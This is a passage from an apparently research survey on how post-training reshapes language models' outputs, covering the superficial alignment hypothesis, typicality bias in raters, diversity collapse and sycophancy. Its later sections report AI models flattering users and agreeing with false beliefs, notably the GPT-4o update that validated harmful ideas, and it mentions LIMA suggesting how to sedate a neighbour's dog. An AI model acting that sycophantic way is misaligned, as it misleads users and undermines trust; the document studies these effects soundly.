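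The opposing view is that most training runs stop too early. *ProRL* (2025), cited in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), claims in its full title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". According to the survey, this side argues that a model given unfamiliar tasks and enough time can discover and reinforce solutions that are really new. Longer training partly solves the sampling problem, because a rare success has more chances to occur, but it also allows more time for the drift towards common answers that Sinha and colleagues describe.

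An answer that a model almost never produces can also become common through small improvements in each of its steps, as happens with mathematical solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of getting a whole solution right shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will solve the problem in 12% of attempts. The complete solution goes from practically absent to fairly common, even though no single step was rare and the change in each was modest.

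This meets the usual description of a new ability and seems to contradict the third mark, but it doesn't rule out pruning. A filter that removed the wrong option at each of the 20 steps would discard all but a millionth of the model's possible answers, and the third mark is little use when a filter removes that much. The example mainly shows that every step can be "already in the base model" even when, for practical purposes, the whole answer is not.

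Tracking individual problems is more informative than comparing totals, because the total can fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) recorded which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts at each stage of training. The model learned to solve some new problems but lost the ability to solve others, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. Yue and colleagues may therefore be right that the total declines but wrong that the model gained nothing.

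The same paper grouped problems by how many of eight attempts had succeeded, and trained on each group separately. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on problems the model already solved more often could produce progressively larger declines. This agrees with the claim in the title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that a suitable choice and order of problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with. The same algorithm can therefore look like pruning or like learning, depending on the training problems.

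The survey calls the success of reinforcement learning "highly contingent" on how close the base model already is to solving the task. When the base model usually succeeds, training mostly makes it more consistent. New behaviour is more likely on tasks near the edge of its ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the model's most frequent answer is correct, and does harm when the correct answer appears only rarely, because a frequent wrong answer can crowd it out. Its proposed method protects these rare correct answers during training. This preserves the base model's abilities, but extending them still takes something else, such as distillation, search or a better sequence of problems.

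## How little fine-tuning a conversational style needs

A base model may need much less fine-tuning to reply politely than to solve hard mathematics problems. The strongest argument for this is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly selects a style of answering. ("Alignment" here means adapting the model to what its users want.) If the hypothesis is right, developers who fine-tune a model to be polite are mainly selecting a way of writing that it already has.

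### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesized in *LIMA* that alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that a model should need few examples to learn a format, so they fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Of these examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from a collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers had to pick the Reddit answers by hand because witty or sarcastic comments there often get more votes than serious ones. Those votes are also human feedback, and a model trained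 on them would presumably have been less conventional.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged its reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. More data of the same kind didn't seem to help. In a separate test on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues used up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, and ChatGPT's ratings of the replies stayed about the same.

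LIMA's thousand training examples included no conversations with several turns. The model could still hold one, but 15 of its 42 replies failed to do what the user asked. After the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training examples, only 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share they rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to have taught a model to converse from scratch.

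LIMA had more difficulty deciding what to refuse. Only 13 of its training examples showed the assistant turning down all or part of a request, and it responded safely to just six of ten test prompts with malicious intent. One user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA suggested a sedating antihistamine in the same obliging tone it used for recipes. Most readers would find the content of this reply inappropriate, despite its conventional style.

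### Which words change

Ratings of finished replies are indirect evidence about what fine-tuning changes. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared models token by token. They had a post-trained model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen.

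The chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and one of its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that ranked lower were often words like "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember", which set the tone or introduce a warning. Facts mostly stayed the same. In one reply whose answer was the Chihuahua, for example, most of the words that carried information, including the breed's name, weight and length, were also the base model's first choices. The two models' choices also matched more often later in a reply.

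These percentages make the models look more alike than they are, because the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had begun. After the words "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could give the answer fluently, but the percentages don't show whether it would have started that way.

A few changed words can make an exact reply very unlikely under the base model. If 7.8% of the tokens in a 200-token reply are fourth or lower in the base model's ranking, that is about 16 tokens. Each has a probability of at most 25%, since at least three others are at least as likely. So even if the base model were certain of every other token, it would produce this exact reply less than once in four billion draws. But a polite answer can take countless forms, and their combined probability could still be high. Comparing ranks along a single reply doesn't measure that combined probability.

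### Prompting instead of training

If the base model only needs to know which style to use, a prompt might be enough. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL, which puts a 671-word prompt before the user's question. The prompt describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant and gives three example exchanges. In these, the assistant typically restates the question in a friendly way, gives a detailed list and ends with a short summary. In one, a user wants to torture a friend for stealing money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

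GPT-4 rated the replies to 800 ordinary prompts on five qualities, such as helpfulness and clarity, using a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT rated the safety of the replies to 200 harmful prompts. The "plain prompt" in the table only marked where the question ended and the answer should begin.

| Model | Average of all six ratings | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain prompt | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 |
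| Llama 2 7B Chat, after RLHF | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, plain prompt | 3.33 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, after RLHF | 4.67 | 5.00 |

By these ratings, three examples did as much for the larger model as Meta's whole post-training. The style of the examples was important. Ordinary examples with plain answers raised the smaller model's average only to 3.18, while a different set of three examples in the URIAL style worked just as well on another base model, Mistral 7B. Lin and colleagues still expect fine-tuning to be necessary for coding, mathematics and tasks that involve acting in an environment.

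A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't permanently remove anything from the model's output distribution. Fine-tuning sometimes did more damage than prompting. Llama 2 70B Chat refused a harmless request for a plot twist in a murder mystery, and Mistral's fine-tuned version denied that Facebook had changed its company name, while the base model prompted with URIAL answered that question correctly.

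*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) is another study of how far prompting can take a base model. It checks whether each answer takes one side of a question or presents both. This distinction is useful because a model that always presents both sides will look less varied across a hundred samples than one that picks a side at random, even though it shows each user more views. The study uses another prompt to get a summary with everything someone would need to write a similar answer. If a base model received such a summary, it would have help with the content of its reply as well as the style, so its success would be weaker evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than URIAL's.

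### The branching factor

Comparing ranks also ignores how certain a model is. Two models can rank the same token first even if one gives it a probability of 30% and the other 99%. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured this difference with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step.

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$ of a reply with $N$ tokens, the branching factor is

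$$B = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)\right).$$

The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy at one step. The formula averages this entropy over the reply and then takes the exponential, which turns the result into a number of options. Twelve equally likely tokens at every step give a branching factor of 12. If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the branching factor is about 1.2. Yang and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each prompt and averaged the entropy over all of them before taking the exponential. For long replies, they replaced the entropy with the negative log-probability of the text the model had written, which has nearly the same value and takes much less computation.

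Post-training typically reduced the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text, by a factor of two to five. In the open models whose intermediate stages could be tested, much of this reduction came from SFT. At the first few positions of a reply, the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. Some narrowing happens without post-training, since base models also become more predictable as a reply gets longer, even when the prompt is a string of random characters.

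Post-training can make a model more reliable without adding to its knowledge. On a set of science and mathematics questions, the base model Llama 3 70B scored 78.0% with the usual sampling settings, and its post-trained version scored 78.5%. With settings that allowed more low-probability tokens, the base model fell to 63.5%, while the post-trained version fell only to 75.9%.

However, the branching factor can't show whether post-training prunes. Before calculating it, Yang and colleagues dropped the least likely tokens at each step, keeping only enough to cover 90% of the probability. The branching factor could therefore be the same whether a crude joke had a 1% chance or none.

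They also tested whether base models already contain these narrow paths. Llama 3 70B, a base model, wrote the replies, but whenever it gave no next token a high probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. A few conventional words were apparently enough to make the rest of the base model's reply predictable. But the small model chose words exactly where the large one was uncertain, so some of the drop may come from removing those choices.

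The bereavement example shows what such a path might look like. In the invented figures given at the start, the base model opens with "I'm so sorry" 3% of the time. Suppose that 95% of replies with this opening are condolences. If another model supplies those three words, the bereaved user will almost certainly get a condolence. The base model's weights haven't changed, so the path was already there. Yang and colleagues infer from the early interventions that the openings supplied by the smaller model had a low probability.

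### The shortest program that adapts a model

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples and writing a 671-word prompt both sound like small interventions, but it isn't obvious how to compare them, or how small an intervention has to be to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring both as computer programs. If $T$ is a task, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a pretrained model, the complexity of the task given the model is

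$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{length of } P : P \text{ scores at least } \delta \text{ on } T \text{ using } \theta\}.$$

The program $P$ can use the model freely but must contain any other information it needs. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program with the model, but would need a very long one without it.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that reach the target. The length of any such program is an upper limit on the complexity. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, others compressed training examples, and others a small set of additional weights. The researchers tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on school mathematics problems, translation from English to French, and following instructions that software can check.

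A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on the mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Another program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. All three models reached their best instruction-following results with a little over 1.25 megabytes.

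In the paper, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph in a standard image dataset, raised Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% in mathematics. A 545-byte program had already achieved 72.2%, so the last six percentage points took about 275 times as much information as everything before them. SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of around 6.2 gigabytes, about as large as the model itself.

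Post-training greatly reduced the program length needed for good performance. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics and 3.1 megabytes for instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference. This may be the main benefit for users, who type short questions and can't be expected to supply three megabytes of guidance. However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the developers included training data for both tasks in post-training, which could explain part of the drop.

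The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. A prompt of a few hundred bytes counts as short even if researchers tried thousands of others first.

### What more training adds

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that performance on tasks such as mathematics kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law, whereas the benefits should run out quickly if fine-tuning only selected a format. It concludes that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

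Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this depends on the target score. A short program may be enough for a good score, while an excellent score takes far more information, as their own results in mathematics suggest. This seems right, but it weakens the hypothesis from the original claim that a model learns its capabilities almost entirely in pretraining to the claim that many tasks merely become easy to do fairly well.

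One comparison in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* also casts doubt on the evidence from LIMA. The paper fine-tuned one model on LIMA's thousand general examples and another on a thousand mathematics problems, then had GPT-4o judge which answers to mathematics questions were better. GPT-4o preferred the first model's answers more often, although many of them were wrong. Preference ratings can therefore level off because the style is already good, even when the content could still improve a lot. This doesn't contradict the claim that a conversational style needs little fine-tuning, but it makes such ratings a poor test of whether a model has more to learn.

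Lambert, in *Beyond "Just Style"*, objects to the idea that style is superficial. He argues that it is closely tied to the information itself, and notes that retelling familiar stories can produce new bestsellers. He compares two Tülu 3 models answering a question about what RLHF is. The one trained only with SFT wrote four paragraphs, while the one that also went through DPO gave similar information with numbered points and headings. He attributes the similarity to their shared base model, which fits the hypothesis well. He disagrees mainly about the value of the change. But he also warns that pushing preference training too far to improve chat performance can seriously harm mathematics and coding, which shouldn't happen if the training only changed how answers are presented.

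### Changes in judgement

Post-training can also make a model worse at telling human text from AI text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The score, d′, is 0 at chance and negative when a model is more inclined to answer "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, but the effect varied a lot with the model, the kind of text and the wording of the question.

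Laubrock trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the models' internal activity, and these separated human from AI texts well. So the models had the information they needed, but they didn't use it well in their answers.

Post-training often had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, but its answers scored −0.88. After SFT they scored 4.54, the test's maximum. This is a good example of fine-tuning bringing out something the model already represented, though the improvement was in the correctness of its answers rather than their style.

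To find where the change happens, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. Replacing the first 8 of the Apertus base model's 32 layers with those from the SFT version lowered its authorship score on textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.50. This drop would not be expected if post-training only adjusted the final wording, because the upper layers should then decide the result. The SFT model itself scored −0.04, so the combination must also have had effects of its own, which make the exact size of the drop less reliable. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis in how the text is represented, but not with the idea that only the last stages of processing change.

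A small amount of fine-tuning can change how well a model distinguishes human text from AI text. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a news text was human or AI. Adding these judgements raised the model's score on new news texts from −0.30 to 4.28. It lowered the score on short chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that identify AI news don't identify AI chat messages in the same way.

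### Selecting a style that was rare

Taken literally, selecting a "subdistribution of formats" means strictly pruning the replies in every other format. None of these experiments tests that directly, because none measures the relative odds of two conventional replies before and after training. The third mark can't settle this either, because a filter that kept only one rare format would also make that format common.

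The small size of the intervention is also weak evidence of how common the replies were beforehand. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress prompts with a code that uses fewer bits for likelier text. A text with probability $p$ under the model takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a one-in-a-million text takes about 20 bits, or less than three bytes. A 500-byte program therefore has room for a prompt that the base model would practically never write by itself. Similarly, LIMA's thousand examples need not have been typical of the base model's replies, since SFT raises the probability of rare replies fastest.

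The limited evidence suggests that some conventional replies were uncommon in base models. With the plain prompt, the two Llama 2 base models scored about 1.5 out of 5 for safety, so they can't usually have answered harmful requests carefully. But Lin and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which gives one reply per prompt and can't distinguish a careful answer with a 10% chance from one with a one-in-a-million chance. To measure how common conventional replies are, someone would have to sample a base model's replies to ordinary prompts, many thousands of times per prompt, and count the conventional ones.

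## What human raters reward: familiar and agreeable text

A small amount of fine-tuning can give a model a polite style, but that doesn't explain why trained models so often give nearly the same polite reply. The ratings may be part of the reason. If raters tend to prefer familiar wording, a reward model fitted to their choices will score it higher, and training on those scores will make the language model more conventional than anyone intended. Raters who like to be agreed with will also make the model more agreeable, which is not always appropriate.

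### Typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) define typicality bias as raters' tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts. They expected to find it because older psychology research had shown, for example, that people tend to like what they have met often and to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful.

They model the reward for a reply $y$ as

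$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log p(y),$$

where $u(y)$ is the reply's true quality and $p(y)$ is its probability under a base model. The base model's probability serves as a measure of typicality because the model has learned to predict an enormous amount of ordinary text. If α is zero, raters care only about quality. If it is positive, the more typical of two equally good replies gets the higher reward.

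Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each reply's correctness and helpfulness separately. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more typical reply tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. This is a moderate bias: under the fitted model, a reply that is one standard deviation more typical than the other is rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

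Correctness is only part of quality. A clear, well-organised reply may be more helpful and also easier to predict, so some of the estimated α may reflect a sensible preference. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models, and the preferred reply was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because they couldn't hold correctness fixed and because GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets.

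### How the bias sharpens the distribution

The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(reward/β). Putting the biased reward into that formula gives

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{(u(y)+\alpha\log p(y))/\beta}}{Z} = \frac{p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log p(y)}$ is the same as $p(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. Equally good replies share the same value of $e^{u(y)/\beta}$, so among them the new probabilities are proportional to $p(y)^\gamma$, with

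$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the bias sharpens the distribution much as Karan and Du did on purpose.

Suppose a model can offer only four condolences, all equally good. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. The replies and their original percentages are invented.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry for your loss." | 40% | 86.6% |
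| "My deepest condolences." | 30% | 12.6% |
| "That must be so hard." | 20% | 0.8% |
| "I wish I knew what to say." | 10% | 0.01% |

The first condolence was four times as likely as the last, but is now about 10,800 times as likely. Strict pruning would have kept the ratio at four to one, so the second mark of pruning is absent. The last condolence now appears in only about one in 12,500 replies, so it looks pruned, even though the raters thought it was as good as the others.

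This illustration probably exaggerates the effect, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a 100-token reply, the total is 100 times the average, so the matching α would be 0.0057. With β = 0.1, γ would then be only 1.06, and the four condolences would end up at 41%, 30%, 20% and 9%.

A small bias can still have a large effect on longer replies, because their probabilities differ far more. If two equally good replies of 100 tokens differ by 0.2 in average log-probability per token, the bias would multiply the odds in favour of the more typical one by about 3 with β = 0.1, and by about 300 with InstructGPT's β of 0.02. The derivation therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

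Typicality bias also explains sameness better than it explains politeness. In the bereavement example, sharpening alone favoured the narrative continuation over the condolence. A condolence becomes the usual reply because raters think it is better, and the bias then helps to decide which condolence nearly everyone gets. In practice, preference training usually starts from a model that SFT has already made polite, so the typical replies are conventional ones to begin with. (The powers in the formula then no longer combine exactly, because the KL penalty refers to the fine-tuned model and the bias to the base model.)

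### Verbalized sampling

If training has only made unusual replies rare, a different prompt might bring them back. Zhang and colleagues tested this with verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several replies and their probabilities instead of a single reply. They reason that the most typical response to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one stock joke, but when the prompt asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a list with some variety.

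With poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. Diversity was measured automatically, by how much the replies to a prompt differed in meaning. Asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three in which a woman named Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

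People noticed the difference too. They rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average was 1.83 with direct prompting and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Asking for five jokes without probabilities gave an average of 2.93, so most of the gain came from asking for a list. For poems, the averages were 1.90 with direct prompting, 2.07 with a list and 2.39 with verbalized sampling.

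Zhang and colleagues ran the most useful test for comparing pruning with reweighting. They had the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 continue poems after each stage of its training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30%, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's score.

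A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the trained model must still have been able to write more varied poems than it usually did. Much of the variety therefore remained in the model, and the first mark of pruning doesn't apply to it. However, two sets of poems can be equally diverse without containing the same kinds of poem, so these scores can't show whether any particular kind had disappeared. Some of the base model's extra diversity may also have been incoherent text, which would be no loss.

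The recovered variety was at least useful for training. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each prompting method, then fine-tuned smaller models on the problems. Average accuracy on three tests was 32.8% without this fine-tuning, 30.6% with problems from direct prompting, and 36.1% with problems from the basic form of verbalized sampling.

The Tülu results also limit what typicality bias in preference data can explain. About 70% of the fall in diversity under direct prompting came during SFT, before the model had trained on any preferences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SFT can reduce diversity too, and say the bias worsens the effects of other causes.

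Models also seem to have learned alternatives that they rarely produce. When asked to name a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet had to list the states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a public collection of pretraining text. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a similar finding that instruction-tuned models kept giving one answer when asked for a random draw but could describe the right distribution in a single reply. The gap between what the models described and what they sampled widened at every stage of post-training.

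A drawback of verbalized sampling is that the model has to write several replies instead of one. It also helps larger models more, and sometimes lowers the quality of smaller models' replies.

### Collapse without biased raters

The loss of variety may also come from the training objective rather than from raters' tastes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the objective specifies a narrow distribution, so a training algorithm that optimizes it perfectly will produce one.

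Their argument uses the same optimum. When β is small, as InstructGPT's was, even a slight difference in reward can give one reply nearly all the probability. But if two replies have the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model, however small β is. A good reply that was rare compared with other good replies will therefore remain rare.

The two explanations predict different results for the four condolences. If their rewards are exactly equal, the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues predicts that their probabilities stay at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, as they would under strict pruning. With typicality bias, equally good replies get unequal rewards, and the most common one becomes more likely.

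They also differ over which reply comes to dominate when an unbiased reward model makes small errors. Suppose it happens to score "I wish I knew what to say" 0.1 points above the other three replies. With β = 0.02, that reply would rise from 10% to 94%, so the model would collapse just as badly, but onto its least typical reply.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good replies that the starting model rarely gives. Under the KL-penalised optimum, replies $a$ and $b$ become equally likely when

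$$r(a) - r(b) = \beta \log\frac{p(b)}{p(a)}.$$

With β = 0.1, the 10% condolence would need a reward about 0.14 higher than the 40% one. The paper reports that the method increased diversity without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. This doesn't show what causes the low diversity, because a bonus for rare replies would probably also offset a bias against them.

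One way to test the explanations would be to collect many replies that independent judges consider equally good, and plot the log odds between them after training against the log odds before. A slope of 1 would mean that training had not changed the odds on average. A slope above 1 would mean that typical replies had become more likely relative to the others, as expected from typicality bias. But this wouldn't prove that raters were responsible, since Sinha and colleagues showed that common replies can become relatively more likely during training even when all the rewards are equal. They attribute this to the goal of maximising average reward, and think the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse and needs careful tuning.

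A better test would be to train two models with the same algorithm and the same β. One would learn from ordinary comparisons, and the other from comparisons balanced so that the more typical reply wins half of the equal-quality pairs. If only the first model became repetitive, the raters' bias would be the likely cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in existing datasets and the diversity of existing models, but didn't train a pair like this.

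Language models can lose variety even without biased raters. Training on verifiable rewards, where a program marks the answers, can narrow the range of problems a model solves. For condolences and stories, where the reward comes from people's opinions, rater bias and reward training itself could both reduce variety, and it isn't clear which matters more.

### Whether model judges prefer predictable writing

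Language models now make many of the preference judgements that people used to make. If post-training led these models to rate predictable writing higher, training on their judgements could make each generation of models more predictable than the last.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for this effect in two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the base model and each later version write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then had every version judge pairs of stories by the other family, and measured how likely it was to pick the more predictable one.

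Training made the models' own writing more predictable. Measured with the other family's base model, surprise per token fell 9.2% after SFT for OLMo-2's stories and 24.9% for Zephyr's. After DPO, it was 7.0% and 24.0% below the level before SFT, so here too the change came mainly from imitation rather than preference training.

When the models judged which of two stories was better, training did not raise any version's estimated preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point. The test used only ten prompts, so an increase of up to about 5 points is still possible on the pairs that differed most. Training did make the models more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first.

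The training also made the judges worse at judging creativity. As a check, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. When asked which was "more creative", the trained judges could no longer reliably choose the real story, and one preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time. All of them passed the check when asked which story was better.

In these two families, then, post-training didn't make models prefer, when judging, the predictable text they tend to write. A model could still acquire that preference in pretraining, and OLMo-2's base model did slightly prefer predictable stories, although Zephyr's didn't. The paper also cites earlier work in which model judges scored predictable text higher than human raters did. Results from two small families are weak evidence about the large models that developers now use to label preferences.

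### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Raters can reward agreement as well as familiar wording. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Its best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) that ChatGPT began praising almost any idea, including harmful ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

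OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

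OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop the sycophantic update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. That response came partly from the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become a training signal. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattering people would do well on such a test, much as a model's scores from a faulty reward model can keep rising while its replies get worse.

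OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes only the new signal from the update, so the exact contribution of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is unknown. But if the explanation is roughly right, feedback made a socially pleasing behaviour more common even though it was often inappropriate. This is hard to describe as pruning, since the problem was an increase in flattery and not the loss of some other reply. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings are good.

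### When preference training increases agreement

Whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic depends on how the rewards are spread among its replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the condition for a user who states a false belief. Let $s$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with the user. Let $A$ be the average of exp(reward/β) over its agreeing replies, and $C$ the same average over its correcting ones. At the KL-penalised optimum, the probability of agreement is

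$$s^* = \frac{sA}{sA + (1-s)C},$$

which is higher than $s$ exactly when $A$ is greater than $C$. If the KL penalty is strong, this comes down to whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward. If it is weak, a few replies with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

In an invented example, the starting model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half. Every correction has a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies are clumsy and have a reward of 0, while the rest are warm and persuasive and have a reward of 3. Agreeing replies therefore have an average reward of 0.3, so raters prefer corrections on the whole. Training with β = 2 lowers agreement from 50% to 45%, but agreement rises to 52% with β = 1 and 85% with β = 0.5. These results differ because a lower β makes the training stronger, while the raters' preferences stay the same.

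The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed in only 0.1% of replies, training with β = 0.5 would raise that to about 0.6%. Shapira and colleagues argue that training amplifies a bias already in the rewards, which they trace to raters' comparisons. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every setup.

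The proposed solution lowers the reward for agreeing replies just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Of all the trained models that meet this condition, the resulting model is the closest, by KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. The penalty makes agreeing replies less likely but still possible, so it reweights replies rather than pruning them.

### Sycophancy before preference training

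Keeping sycophancy from increasing during preference training wouldn't help much if a model were already sycophantic before that stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

They used three tests. The first counts how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The second counts how often it sides with an opinion after the user has described their background and beliefs. The third looks at personal advice, and counts how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. These are the averages over the three models:

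| Test | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattering personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increase in the second and third tests came during SFT. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after preference training, during what the paper describes as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The base models were the most likely to give up correct answers, so post-training reduced this kind of sycophancy while increasing the others.

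Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In two of the three families, the SFT and preference data activated it about equally on average, but there was far more SFT data, and the individual datasets that activated it most strongly were all for SFT. They conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than raters' preferences, but acknowledge that this measure doesn't prove the data caused the sycophancy.

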